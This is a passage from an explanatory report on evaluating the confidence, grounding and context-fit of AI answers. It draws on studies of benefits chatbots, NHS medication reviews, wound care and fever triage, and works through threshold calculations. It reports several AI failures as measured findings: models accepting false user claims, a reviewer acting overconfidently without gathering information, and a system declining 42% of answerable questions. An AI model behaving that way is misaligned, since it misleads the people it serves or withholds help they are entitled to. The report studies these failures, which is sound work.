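| Qwen3.8, five documents | 49.8% | 21.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.8, full system | 7.5% | 87.4% | 94.6% |

With five documents, both models abstained much more often, because the documents were only abstracts and often lacked the detail needed to answer. Fischer and colleagues describe simple retrieval as worse than none because it lowered accuracy, but it also reduced the share of questions that Qwen3.8 answered wrongly, from 57% to 29%. Simple retrieval was therefore safer than no retrieval if wrong answers are dangerous and a person can handle the questions left unanswered. The full system was more accurate than either and gave fewer wrong answers, because it could keep searching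 and read the papers themselves.

A third model, gpt-oss-20b, explicitly declined to answer only 6% of the 199 questions with five documents, but it stopped without giving any answer on 162 of them, which looks more like a technical failure than caution.

The two studies differ in their models, questions and prompts, so they do not give a general figure for the effect of retrieval on abstention. They also measured whether the models answered, not how much confidence the models expressed. To measure retrieval's effect on expressed confidence, a developer would have to run the system with and without retrieval and compare the results on questions where retrieval had failed.

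Fischer and colleagues suggest a good way to create such questions. They asked 50 questions, then removed the papers that contained the answers and asked them again with internet access off. Qwen3.8 had answered 27 correctly with the papers available. Without them, it declined to answer 24 of those 27, got 2 right and got 1 wrong. An earlier version of the system had declined only 20% of such questions, and this rose to 67% after an upgrade that added an explicit check for whether the collection contained the source. The drawback of this caution is that the final system also declined to answer 42% of the 50 questions when the papers were available. The charity could run the same test by removing the southern leaflet and asking about the southern limit.

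### When the context conflicts with training

The chatbot may have the correct leaflet and still give a figure it learned in training. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which some models kept to a wrong answer despite correct evidence in the prompt, while others accepted false evidence because it was fluently written.

To study this, Perez gave models a short brief about a neighborhood in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi, with figures such as the number of residents within walking distance. Software had calculated all the figures, so the models only had to read them. The evaluation then labelled each claim by whether it came from the brief or from training, and by whether it was correct. The second label matters because a claim from training can be true. A faithfulness score counts such a claim as an error, while a test of factual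 accuracy counts it as correct even if the model ignored the brief.

Each case also included a false statement from the user that the brief contradicted. Perez tested 16 model configurations ten times on each case, since a model may resist the false statement on one run and accept it on another. Resistance depended more on the model's family and generation than on its size. It was also partly independent of how well the model read the brief, so a model can report the figures accurately when asked and still give in when the user insists on different ones. A buyer cannot assume that a larger model will resist false statements better, or that a model that scores well on ordinary questions will resist them.

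The audio benchmark gives an idea of how common the problem is. Some of its questions assume something false about a recording, for example by asking how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. Soi and colleagues found that Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the two best of the ten models they tested, hallucinated on 35% of the questions about sounds that were not there and on 56% of those that misdescribed something that was there. Some of these errors probably come from mishearing the clip, which would not happen with a leaflet.

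An instruction to abstain may not be enough here. Mohammadi cites work by Setiawan (2026) on small models, in which such an instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A model without the southern limit can detect that it is missing, but an old southern leaflet with last year's limit appears to answer the question.

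## Measuring whether answers fit the situation of use

An answer can agree with every document the model received and still be wrong for the person who asked. Li and colleagues call this a contextual error. In one of their examples, a patient arrives at an emergency department with severe symptoms, and the record shows a referral to a cancer specialist that the patient never followed up. Repeating the obvious advice to book the appointment will not help if the patient lives far from the clinic, has no transport or childcare, or cannot take time off work.

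This advice would get a perfect faithfulness score, because the record does contain an unused referral. Coverage would not reveal the problem either, because the record has nothing about transport. To find contextual errors, an evaluator therefore needs information about the case from outside the record.

### Where context goes missing

Sometimes a relevant fact is in the patient's record but the software does not retrieve it. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) argues that discussion of clinical AI focuses too much on precision errors, such as hallucinations, and should turn to recall errors, especially failures to retrieve patient data. Faithfulness measures precision, so it can miss these failures. If the software passes 20 entries from a long record to the model and leaves out a penicillin allergy,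 a recommendation of penicillin contradicts nothing the model received.

The model may also receive the fact and fail to use it. *RxEval* (2026), a test of prescribing, separates oversight errors from reasoning errors. In an oversight error, the model ignores something in the record, such as an allergy. In a reasoning error, it fails to draw a necessary conclusion, for example that blood results indicate kidney damage and the prescription should change. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a neurologist reviewed a model's work on 60 visits by 20 patients and found that it sometimes treated old medicines as current or missed changes between visits.

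Finally, nobody may have recorded the fact at all. Better retrieval cannot help then, and the system or a person has to ask.

### An AI medication reviewer in the NHS

The most direct test is to have an expert check the system's answers on real records. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, did this for medication reviews, in which a clinician checks whether a patient's medicines are still safe and suitable. They had access to the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in northwest England.

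They first looked for an answer key that would be easier to produce. The records contain codes for the results of past reviews, but these were no use because the share of medicines changed within three months was almost the same where the codes indicated a problem (30.8%) as where they indicated none (30.2%). Standard prescribing rules, such as the rule against giving beta-blockers to people with asthma, worked better, but an experienced clinician disagreed with 22 of the 73 alerts they produced.

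A judge model would need the patient's details to do better. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found no study that had checked whether its judge had this information or used it properly.

Normand and colleagues therefore relied on the clinician. They selected 300 patients: 100 who had triggered a prescribing rule, 100 similar patients who had not, and 100 other patients who also had not, half of whom the AI system had flagged. They excluded 23 because of poor data, leaving 277. The system was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and it had no drug reference or guidelines to consult. For each patient, it listed any problems and proposed how to address them.

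The clinician first scored whether the system flagged a patient who had a problem. If it did, the clinician scored whether it identified all the problems correctly and, if so, whether the proposed action was right.

| What the system had to do | Patients | Fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a patient who had a problem | 206 | 206 (100%) |
| Identify that patient's problems | 206 | 121 (58.7%) |
| Propose the right action, having identified the problems | 121 | 71 (58.7%) |
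| Leave a patient without a problem unflagged | 71 | 59 (83.1%) |

The system's output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), and for only 34% of those who had a problem. Many of the other answers were partly right. The system never got all of a patient's problems wrong, and only four of the 121 proposed actions were entirely wrong. Most evaluations would report only the 100% sensitivity and 83.1% specificity, which look excellent but don't show how often the output was fully correct.

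Scoring in stages also matters for calibration. The prompt asked the system for the probability that the patient needed an intervention. Even if that number were perfectly calibrated, a pharmacist who read "95%" would learn only that the patient probably needed some intervention, not whether the proposed one was right.

### What the system got wrong

Normand and colleagues found 178 separate failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

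| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, mostly acting before gathering information | 51 | Pausing a drug that a specialist had prescribed, without consulting the specialist |
| Following a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines that a frail woman of 80 had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how British healthcare works | 30 | Taking two strengths of one tablet for a duplicate |
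| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging an alternative |
| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Taking a heart medicine, Monomil XL, for an opioid |

Factual errors made up 14% of the failures, and Normand and colleagues attribute the other 86% to poor reasoning about context.

In one case, a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had high blood sugar and no insulin prescription in her record. The system recommended starting insulin urgently. But people with type 1 diabetes need insulin, so she must already have been getting it, probably through a hospital-supplied pump that was missing from her family doctor's record. Checking the system's evidence against that record would not have revealed the problem.

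Another woman, aged 56, had prescriptions for both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure medicine. The system called this a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The system made this error even though its prompt included a warning that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose.

The figure of 86% depends on how the researchers drew the categories. They used "overconfidence" as a label for a kind of behavior, without comparing stated confidence with accuracy. That category includes nine patients for whom the system missed a specific risk, such as methotrexate without the folic acid that should accompany it. The "unsafe methods" category includes four cases of abruptly stopping a medicine that patients need to taper off. These 13 failures look at least as much like gaps in medical knowledge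 as failures of context. Counting them as factual would raise the factual share to 21%, which still leaves context as the main problem.

The remedy is less clear. Normand and colleagues argue that larger knowledge bases and better retrieval will not address the main failures. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities and also found that applying knowledge to the particular patient was the largest source of failure, at 35% to 48%. However, it reports that retrieving medical knowledge recovered much of the lost performance. Both could be right, since a database could include the British habit of combining tablets, but no reference work would show where one woman gets her insulin.

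### How much harm, and how far to trust the result

A clinician also graded the harm each failure would probably cause if someone followed the recommendation without checking it. The clinician graded 48.3% of failures as causing no harm, 43.5% as mild and 7.5% as moderate. In the one failure that could have caused severe harm, the system recommended stopping verapamil immediately without finding out that the patient took it to control their heart rate. No failure seemed likely to cause death. Moderate and severe failures together occurred about once for every 20 patients reviewed. Normand and colleagues caution that routine medication reviews offer fewer chances for serious harm than emergency decisions do.

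These grades are predictions. Nobody treated a patient on the system's advice, as happens in trials that measure patient outcomes.

The accuracy figures are probably too high, because one clinician marked all the answers while able to see the system's output. Normand and colleagues estimated the effect by running the system ten times per patient. The new runs flagged 96.4% of the patients who had been flagged originally, but left unflagged only 62.9% of those who had not. At those rates, a new run would agree with the clinician about whether there was a problem for about 88% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the output the clinician had seen. If seeing the output had made no difference, the two figures should have been about the same.

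The clinician also had only the data given to the system, which was coded and lacked doctors' written notes and complete hospital records. Both may therefore have missed some contextual errors, such as the lack of transport in the emergency department example.

Other features of the study may have made the system perform worse than it could have. The prompt required specific, decisive actions, not just a referral to a specialist, which may have caused some of the overconfidence. The system could not ask questions or look anything up. More capable models have appeared since, although extra reasoning did not help this one. A judge model scored its output at 0.459 out of 1 with medium reasoning effort and 0.435 with high.

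The sample included more complicated patients than an ordinary practice would have, and the system did worse on them. Based on the clinician's marks, its average score was 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Anyone who uses these results to judge another system should compare the two groups of patients first.

### Changing one fact

An evaluator can also test whether a system uses context by changing a single fact and asking again. If the woman in the southern country has savings of 8,000, the benefits chatbot should tell her she cannot claim. If she lives in the north instead, or has savings of 5,000, the answer should change to yes. If only her name is different, the answer should stay the same.

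The test needs some changes of detail that should alter the answer and some that should not. A chatbot that refuses everyone would pass every test in which the answer should stay the same, and one that reacts to any new detail could pass many of those in which it should change. Someone who knows the rules has to decide in advance which facts matter, but the charity does not need an expert to mark each answer.

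Normand and colleagues produced three versions of each patient's record, identical except for a line giving the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black, a change that should have had no effect. They ran the system three times on each version, and the average scores were 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471. The similar averages are reassuring, but they could hide changes that helped some patients and hurt others. The test also does not show whether the system would change its advice when it should, for example if the record stated that the patient was dying.

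Repeated runs are essential here. Across ten runs on the same unchanged record, the system's best and worst scores differed by an average of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who ran the system only once before the change and once after could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the new fact.

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) cites two medical benchmarks that change cases in this way: MamaBench, for maternal and child health, and MedEinst, for diagnosis.

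### Adding context in steps

A third approach is to keep the questions fixed and give the model more context each time. If the errors disappear, missing information was the cause. Bali and colleagues did this in the wound-care study, with these average error rates across the seven models:

| Context supplied | Average error |
|---|---|
| Conversation and basic instructions | 68% |
| The same, plus the full 14-step procedure | 63% |
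| The same, plus the aftercare handout | 55% |

Even with all the aids provided, the best model made an error in 39% of its answers. Because the handout was always added last, the study cannot show how much it would have helped without the procedure.

Adding the procedure also changed the kinds of error. Thirty-five answers began to introduce a later step too early, while only seven stopped doing so. For example, a patient at the hand-washing step asked, "Do I do it?" Given only the conversation, GPT-4o answered that they should wash their hands. When also given the procedure, it added that they could then put the supplies on the counter. The procedure included the next step but not how far the patient had got. Adding the handout did not have this effect.

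Unlike in the NHS study, plain medical or procedural mistakes were the largest group of errors for most models, even with the handout. About a third of errors came from models assuming something about an object or wound they could not see, or moving on too early. These shares are rough because the human annotators checked whether the judge model was right that an answer contained an error, but not what kind of error it was.

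Bali and colleagues then tested six models, three of them newer, with explicit instructions not to assume anything they could not see and not to move on early. These models made errors in 47.5% of answers on average across the three levels of context, compared with 62% for the original seven. The change of models may explain part of the improvement.

The researchers, including a medical professional, also wrote reference answers from the same information and compared the models' answers with them. When a patient asked, "This is Vaseline, right?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that it appeared to be, although it could not see the packet. The reference answer was that the Vaseline is in a labeled packet, which the patient could check. For a question about whether a dressing was the right size, the reference answer was that it should cover the wound completely. A test that accepts only a direct answer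 or a refusal would miss answers that tell the patient how to check, which are often the most useful.

The patients were practicing on a mock wound in a clinic, and most were older adults. At home they might ask about pain, bleeding or infection instead. The models also worked only from transcripts, so a system with a camera might resolve some of the uncertainty but make new mistakes in interpreting the images.

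### How local costs change the best choice

Whether an answer fits also depends on what the local health system can do with it. Gabriel and Olawuyi tested three models on 200 invented cases of fever, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to 19 health centers in Oyo State, Nigeria. For each patient, the model had to choose between treatment at the health center, referral that day and immediate referral to a hospital. These counts follow from the published results:

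| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred immediately, of 100 | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| Same-day cases kept at the health center, of 60 | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| Same-day cases referred immediately, of 60 | 51 | 34 | 0 |
| Mild cases referred unnecessarily, of 40 | 19 | 9 | 2 |

An earlier version of the benchmark counted an emergency as safely handled unless the model kept the patient at the health center. All three models scored 100% on that measure, although Llama 3.1 8B had delayed care in 77 of the 100 emergencies by choosing same-day referral. Such a delay could be fatal for a patient with meningitis or severe sepsis.

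The choice between the two larger models is harder, because both caught every emergency. Claude made 70 referrals that were unnecessary or too urgent and wrongly kept four patients at the health center. Llama 3.3 70B made 43 such referrals and wrongly kept 21 patients. If each excessive referral costs 1 and each patient wrongly kept costs k, the totals are:

Claude: 70 + 4k

Llama 3.3 70B: 43 + 21k

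The totals are equal when k is about 1.6. Claude is the better choice if wrongly keeping a patient does more harm than that, which seems likely where the hospital is close and has free beds. Llama could be better where each referral means a long journey to a full hospital.

Gabriel and Olawuyi assigned a penalty to every kind of error in three imagined health systems and found a different best option in each. Where missed emergencies carried the largest penalty, a rule that referred everybody immediately beat all three models. Where hospitals were nearly full, Llama 3.1 8B did best, but only slightly better than a rule that referred everybody the same day. A buyer should therefore compare a model with simple rules as well as with other models, and closely examine any penalty estimates that favor a model that delays most emergencies.

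With balanced costs, the researchers report a slightly lower cost per patient for Llama 3.3 70B (1.86) than for Claude (1.91). But applying their published costs to the counts above gives 0.9 to 1.0 for Llama and 0.7 to 0.9 for Claude, which reverses the order. The cost weights are illustrative, and half of the cases were emergencies, a far larger share than a health center would normally see. Both researchers also work for Iyawo Health, which runs an AI triage service. The study's rankings are therefore weak evidence about which model to buy, but the calculation with k does not depend on the disputed costs.

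### Whether safety belongs to the model or the deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about safety have no answer until someone specifies the context of use. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the harmful content on the page behind the link. The model has no access to that page, so it could avoid helping only by refusing to write emails at all.

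The insulin case is similar because the model could not see the hospital's records. But Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and they explicitly exclude people's overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice from their argument. They write that studying models makes sense for understanding those harms, so their essay does not support the view that testing a medical chatbot before release is pointless.

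In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Cullen is discussing where to put safeguards, but testing can be divided in much the same way. A model that mistakes Monomil XL for an opioid will be wrong in every clinic, so a developer can test for that without knowing who will use the model. The developer can also test before release whether the model understands combined prescriptions, but needs British cases to do so. Finding out whether a hospital's insulin pumps appear in family doctors' records requires checking the records in that area.

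Even for general properties, test results depend on how the evaluator runs the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test, and that the format could reverse the ranking of models. It recommends testing the model, before deployment, in every set-up that developers and their customers intend to use. For the charity, this means testing the complete chatbot, with its prompt, its leaflets and questions from both countries.

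*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update at any time. If the model behind the benefits chatbot were updated, the charity would have to run its tests again, even if its leaflets and users had not changed.

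## Setting thresholds and writing a requirement that can be tested

A confidence score makes a system safer only if a rule uses it to choose an action, such as showing the answer, withholding it or passing the question to a person. Choosing the rule requires weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the benefit of a right one.

### When to answer and when to abstain

Suppose a right answer gains b, a wrong answer costs c, and abstaining gains and costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it gains on average

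p × b − (1 − p) × c

which is above zero when

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, then b = 1 and c = 9, and the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.9.

The rule depends on the actual probability that an answer is right, but the system can only compare its own confidence with the threshold. In the charity's test, the benefits chatbot gave 600 answers with a confidence of 0.95, and 510 of them were right. With a threshold of 0.9, it gives all 600 answers, gaining 510 units and losing 90 × 9 = 810, so the charity's users are 300 units worse off than if it had abstained. If it had reported a confidence of 0.85, which was its actual accuracy on these answers, it would have abstained.

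It would also have abstained on everything else, because its other answers were right only 70% and 60% of the time. Calibration makes this chatbot harmless but useless at a threshold of 0.9. To be useful, it would have to identify a group of answers that are right more than 90% of the time, which requires better accuracy or better discrimination.

The same overconfidence is harmless at some other thresholds. If the penalty for a wrong answer is only 2, the threshold is 0.67. The chatbot then answers at 0.95 and 0.75 and abstains at 0.55, as it would with the corrected levels of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60. Miscalibration changes a decision only when the threshold lies between the stated confidence and the true accuracy.

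Abstaining usually has effects of its own, which change the threshold. If handing the question to an adviser is worth v on average, after allowing for the adviser's time, the threshold becomes (c + v)/(b + c). A good adviser, with v = 0.5, raises it from 0.90 to 0.95. If people have nowhere else to ask when the system abstains, v is negative, and at v = −0.5 the threshold falls to 0.85.

### Net benefit, and how miscalibration does harm

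Medical statisticians make the same comparison with a measure called net benefit:

NB = TP/N − (FP/N) × pt/(1 − pt)

Here N is the number of people, and pt is the predicted risk above which doctors treat. TP is the number of people treated who would otherwise have fallen ill, and FP is the number treated who would have stayed well without treatment. The fraction pt/(1 − pt) is the harm of an unnecessary treatment divided by the benefit of a necessary one.

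A treatment threshold therefore implies a judgment about harm and benefit, even if nobody states it. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, give the example of US guidelines from 2013, which recommended statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) for people with a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease above 7.5%. That threshold implies that the benefit to someone who needs the drug is about 12 times the harm to someone who doesn't. Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, report that the British threshold in 2011 was 20%, which implies a ratio of 4 by the same formula. They point out that guideline committees also weigh factors such as the available alternatives and the uncertainty of the evidence, so neither ratio is a pure estimate of harm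 and benefit.

Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 100 have a true risk of 20%, 300 have a risk of 5% and 600 have a risk of 2%. Doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 7.5%.

| What the model reports | People treated | Would have fallen ill | Would have stayed well | Net benefit per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true risk | 100 | 20 | 80 | 13.5 |
| Twice the true risk | 400 | 35 | 365 | 5.4 |
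| Four times the true risk | 1,000 | 47 | 953 | −30.3 |
| A third of the true risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four versions rank the patients in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. Doubling the predicted risks removes more than half of the benefit, and quadrupling them makes the model worse than treating nobody. Underestimates can make a model worse than treating everybody. If 1,000 older people all have a true risk of 10% and the model predicts 5%, doctors treat none of them and lose a net benefit of 27.

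Mishra and colleagues prove that, among all versions of a risk model that rank patients in the same order, net benefit is highest if and only if the model is calibrated at the treatment threshold. Errors at other risk levels matter less. With a 7.5% threshold, for example, a patient whose true risk is 20% gets the drug whether the model's estimate is 20% or 40%. The paper cites evidence that the calculator US doctors used with this threshold substantially overestimated risk, which would have led to overtreatment.

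The proof assumes that the threshold reflects the real harms and benefits. Rapsomaniki and colleagues show that when it doesn't, a model that overestimates risk can appear better than a calibrated one. For example, if a drug costs almost nothing and helps even people at low risk, everyone should have it. If the guideline sets a high threshold anyway, the model that overestimates risk will appear better because more people get the drug. The threshold therefore needs its own justification before anyone uses net benefit to judge a model's calibration.

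Mishra and colleagues suggest recalibrating a model for the threshold at which it will be used, if there is only one. Standard logistic recalibration, which uses the same formula as Platt scaling, fits all risk levels at once. One of their two alternatives gives more weight to patients near the threshold, and the other searches directly for the correction with the highest net benefit. Both gave higher estimated net benefit than existing methods on part of a large US heart study. The weighted method's correction is less precise because it makes less use of data from other patients.

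They also offer a quick check of whether recalibration is worthwhile. The developer keeps the ratio of harm to benefit fixed, tries every possible cutoff on the original scores and looks for the highest net benefit. For the model that doubles every risk, moving the cutoff from 7.5% to 15% would recover the full net benefit of 13.5.

### Deciding which answers a person should check

Selective prediction means accepting the outputs with the highest confidence and abstaining on the rest. Researchers usually call the share accepted "coverage", but that word has another meaning here. If the charity accepts only the chatbot's answers with 0.95 confidence, it accepts 60% of them and 15% of those are wrong. If it also accepts those with 0.75 confidence, it accepts 90% and 20% are wrong. Accepting everything gives an error rate of 22%, so rejecting 40% of the answers lowers the error rate by only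 7 percentage points.

What happens to the rest matters just as much. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose judging the agent and its human reviewers as one system:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted work + share reviewed × accuracy after review

If the charity accepts the answers at 0.95 and its advisers get 95% of the others right, the reliability is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89. To reach 0.90, the advisers would have to be right 97.5% of the time. Since they would see mostly the harder questions, they may be right less often than usual.

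Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI data company Scale AI, tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one type of audit, the agent had to decide whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and state its confidence. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. But to reach a reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. For a hospital that pays clinicians to do the reviews, that difference probably matters more than the 0.3 points of accuracy.

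The procedure also guards against choosing a threshold that happens to suit the test questions. The evaluator selects the threshold on one set of cases, freezes it and tests it on another set. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability meets the target. If it fails, the evaluator may not adjust the threshold and retest the system on the same cases.

Suppose a test must show with 95% confidence that a system is right at least 90% of the time, and it has 300 cases with known outcomes. The system has to get at least 279 right (93%) to pass. A score of 273 (91%) fails, because a system whose true accuracy was below 90% could easily do that well by luck. A system with a true accuracy of 95% would pass about 19 times in 20. One with a true accuracy of 92% also meets the target but would fail about 70% of such tests, so a developer whose system is only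 slightly better than required needs a much larger test.

The result holds only if future cases resemble the test cases and the test cases are independent, so ten runs on the same patient's record don't count as ten cases. A single reliability figure also gives every failure the same weight, so a safety requirement will usually need the extra limit on severe failures that Chatrath and colleagues allow for.

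### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the system returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The method guarantees how often the set includes the right answer, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

Suppose the benefits chatbot gives a probability to each of three options: the person can claim, cannot claim, or must supply more information. The charity takes 99 questions with known answers and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the chatbot gave to the right option, so a higher score means a worse prediction. For a 90% guarantee, the charity sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. With n questions and a permitted error rate of α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. If that score is 0.85, the chatbot lists every option with a probability of at least 0.15 for each new question. The user sees the answer if only one option qualifies;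 otherwise, the question goes to an adviser.

The guarantee depends on the new question coming from the same source as the 99 old ones, an assumption called exchangeability. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any place in the order of all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, the set includes the right option.

The guarantee applies only to the average across all sets, and sets with a single option can be wrong much more often. Suppose that, of 1,000 questions, 600 produce two options, one of which is right, and 400 produce a single option, which is right for 300 of them. The sets include the right answer 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but a quarter of the single answers are wrong.

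The guarantee is also an average over users. If the sets always include the right answer for northern users and never do for southern users, who ask 10% of the questions, the 90% guarantee still holds. If southern users later ask 40% of the questions, only 60% of the sets will include the right answer, because the mix of questions has changed. The charity could fix this by using separate sets of old questions for the two countries. That would not help if the southern government changed the savings limit, since the answers recorded for the old southern questions would then be wrong.

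### Thresholds for a grounding filter

A filter that blocks answers with low grounding scores can make two kinds of mistake, letting unsupported answers through and blocking good ones. Suppose a developer tests a filter on 1,000 answers, of which 900 are supported by the source and 100 are not, and gets these invented but plausible results:

| Minimum score | Unsupported answers passed | Supported answers blocked |
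|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 360 |

If passing an unsupported answer is k times as harmful as blocking a supported one, the total harm for the three minimums, from lowest to highest, is 18 + 40k, 90 + 20k and 360 + 5k. The lowest minimum is best if k is below 3.6, and the highest is best if k is above 18. A shopping assistant and a drug-dosing assistant could therefore reasonably use the same filter with very different minimums.

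The best threshold also depends on how often the model gives unsupported answers. At 0.7, the filter blocks 80 unsupported answers and 90 supported ones. If the developer switches to a better model that gives 20 unsupported answers per 1,000, and the filter keeps the same error rates, the filter will block 16 unsupported answers and 98 supported ones. Most people who see the standard refusal message would then have received a supported answer without the filter.

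### Agents that take many steps

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will get 20 steps in a row right only 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. To complete 20 steps correctly 90% of the time, it would need to get each one right 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error makes the task fail. But errors tend to cluster in the hardest tasks, and agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, so real success rates may be higher. If an agent fixes four out of five of its errors before they affect the result, each step succeeds 99% of the time after fixes, and the 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time.

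A confidence threshold applied to each step separately can miss the risk that builds up across steps. Suppose an agent is about to make a payment at step 11. It may be 95% confident that this step follows from its work so far, and that estimate may be perfectly calibrated. But if there is a 60% chance that the first ten steps were all correct, the chance that the payment is correct is only 57%. The developer should compare the threshold with the agent's confidence in the whole chain.

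The abstention rule also suggests when an agent should stop and ask. If opening the wrong document does a tenth as much harm as opening the right one does good, the agent should go ahead whenever its chance of being right is above 9%. If paying the wrong person does 99 times as much harm as a correct payment does good, the threshold is 99%. It makes more sense for the agent to ask just before actions that are hard to undo than after a fixed number of steps. If the person who approves a payment also checks the ten steps that led to it, this removes the doubt that accumulated over those steps.

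Interruptions like these are harder to evaluate than a final accept-or-reject review because they change the agent's later steps. A developer can try many thresholds for a final review on the same saved runs, but Chatrath and colleagues note that the developer has to run or simulate each interruption rule separately.

### From a hazard to a requirement

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have long written requirements for systems that can kill people. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) summarizes their process in eight steps. The engineers first describe the environment and what the system should do in it. They then look for hazards, write safety requirements to control them, and check that the requirements cover every hazard. Only then do they specify how the system will work and verify that it meets the requirements. The last step is an assurance case,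 a reasoned argument that all of this is good enough.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents of modern aircraft have come from requirements that did not deal with the hazards, and none has come from a failure of verification. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt properly with the possibility that a single sensor would fail. Verification is much harder for AI, because nobody knows in detail how a trained model will behave. But the aircraft accidents are still a reason to spend at least as much effort on the hazard as on the metric.

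The hospital assistant that answers questions about drug doses passes any answer below 80% confidence to a pharmacist. Under the abstention rule, this threshold is right if a wrong dose does four times as much harm as a right dose does good, but the harm from an overdose is very likely greater than that. The hospital would do better to base the threshold on how much harm it is willing to tolerate.

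Suppose the hospital decides that no more than one dangerous dose a year should reach a patient through the assistant. The assistant will release about 20 doses a day, or 7,300 a year, without a pharmacist's check. Nurses check doses before giving them and catch nine out of ten dangerous ones. The assistant can therefore release at most ten dangerous doses a year, or 1 in 730. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, the hospital must test about 2,200 released doses and find no dangerous ones.

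A vague requirement might be: "The assistant shall be well calibrated, rely on approved sources and refer uncertain cases to a pharmacist." Any vendor could claim to meet it. A testable version would fill in the details:

| Part | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient receives an overdose that no pharmacist has checked |
| Safety requirement | At most 1 in 730 of the doses released without a pharmacist's check is dangerous |
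| Meaning of "dangerous" | Above the safe maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function, in the judgment of two pharmacists who cannot see the assistant's confidence |
| Confidence signal | The percentage stated in the answer, using the final prompt and model version |
| Population | Consecutive questions from the wards that will use the assistant, with separate results for children and for patients with poor kidney function |
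| Threshold | The confidence level for release, chosen on other data and fixed before the test |
| Source grounding | Software confirms that the dose appears in the current approved list |
| Situational grounding | No release if the record lacks a recent weight or kidney test |
| Sample size and pass mark | 2,200 released doses, none of them dangerous |
| Fallback | A pharmacist decides. If none is available, the assistant gives no dose and the doctor consults the approved list |
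| Expiry | The result lapses if the model, prompt, drug list or wards change |

The table has no maximum ECE because the hazard comes from wrong doses with confidence above the release threshold, and the test counts those directly. If pharmacists also read the percentages on the doses they review, and check those marked 75% less carefully than those marked 40%, the hospital should also require calibration at those levels.

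The sample is large enough for all patients together but not for every group. If it includes 150 doses for children and none is dangerous, that shows only that the rate of dangerous doses for children is below about 1 in 50. The hospital could collect more cases, or send all children's doses to a pharmacist until it has enough.

Marking 2,200 doses is a lot of work, and adding another safeguard might take less. Bloomfield and Rushby describe guards, which are components simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly and which check the output of a less trustworthy component. If a guard blocked nine out of ten of the assistant's dangerous doses, a limit of 1 in 73 would be enough for the assistant, and marking about 220 doses without finding a dangerous one would show that it met that limit. But this calculation holds only if the guard and the nurses miss different errors. If both compare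 the dose with the same printed maximum, neither will catch an error in that maximum.

The requirement also misses a hazard, which is the kind of gap Bloomfield and Rushby warn about. It covers overdoses, but too little insulin or too weak an antibiotic can also kill, so an assistant could pass the test and still be dangerous.

### What laws and standards ask for

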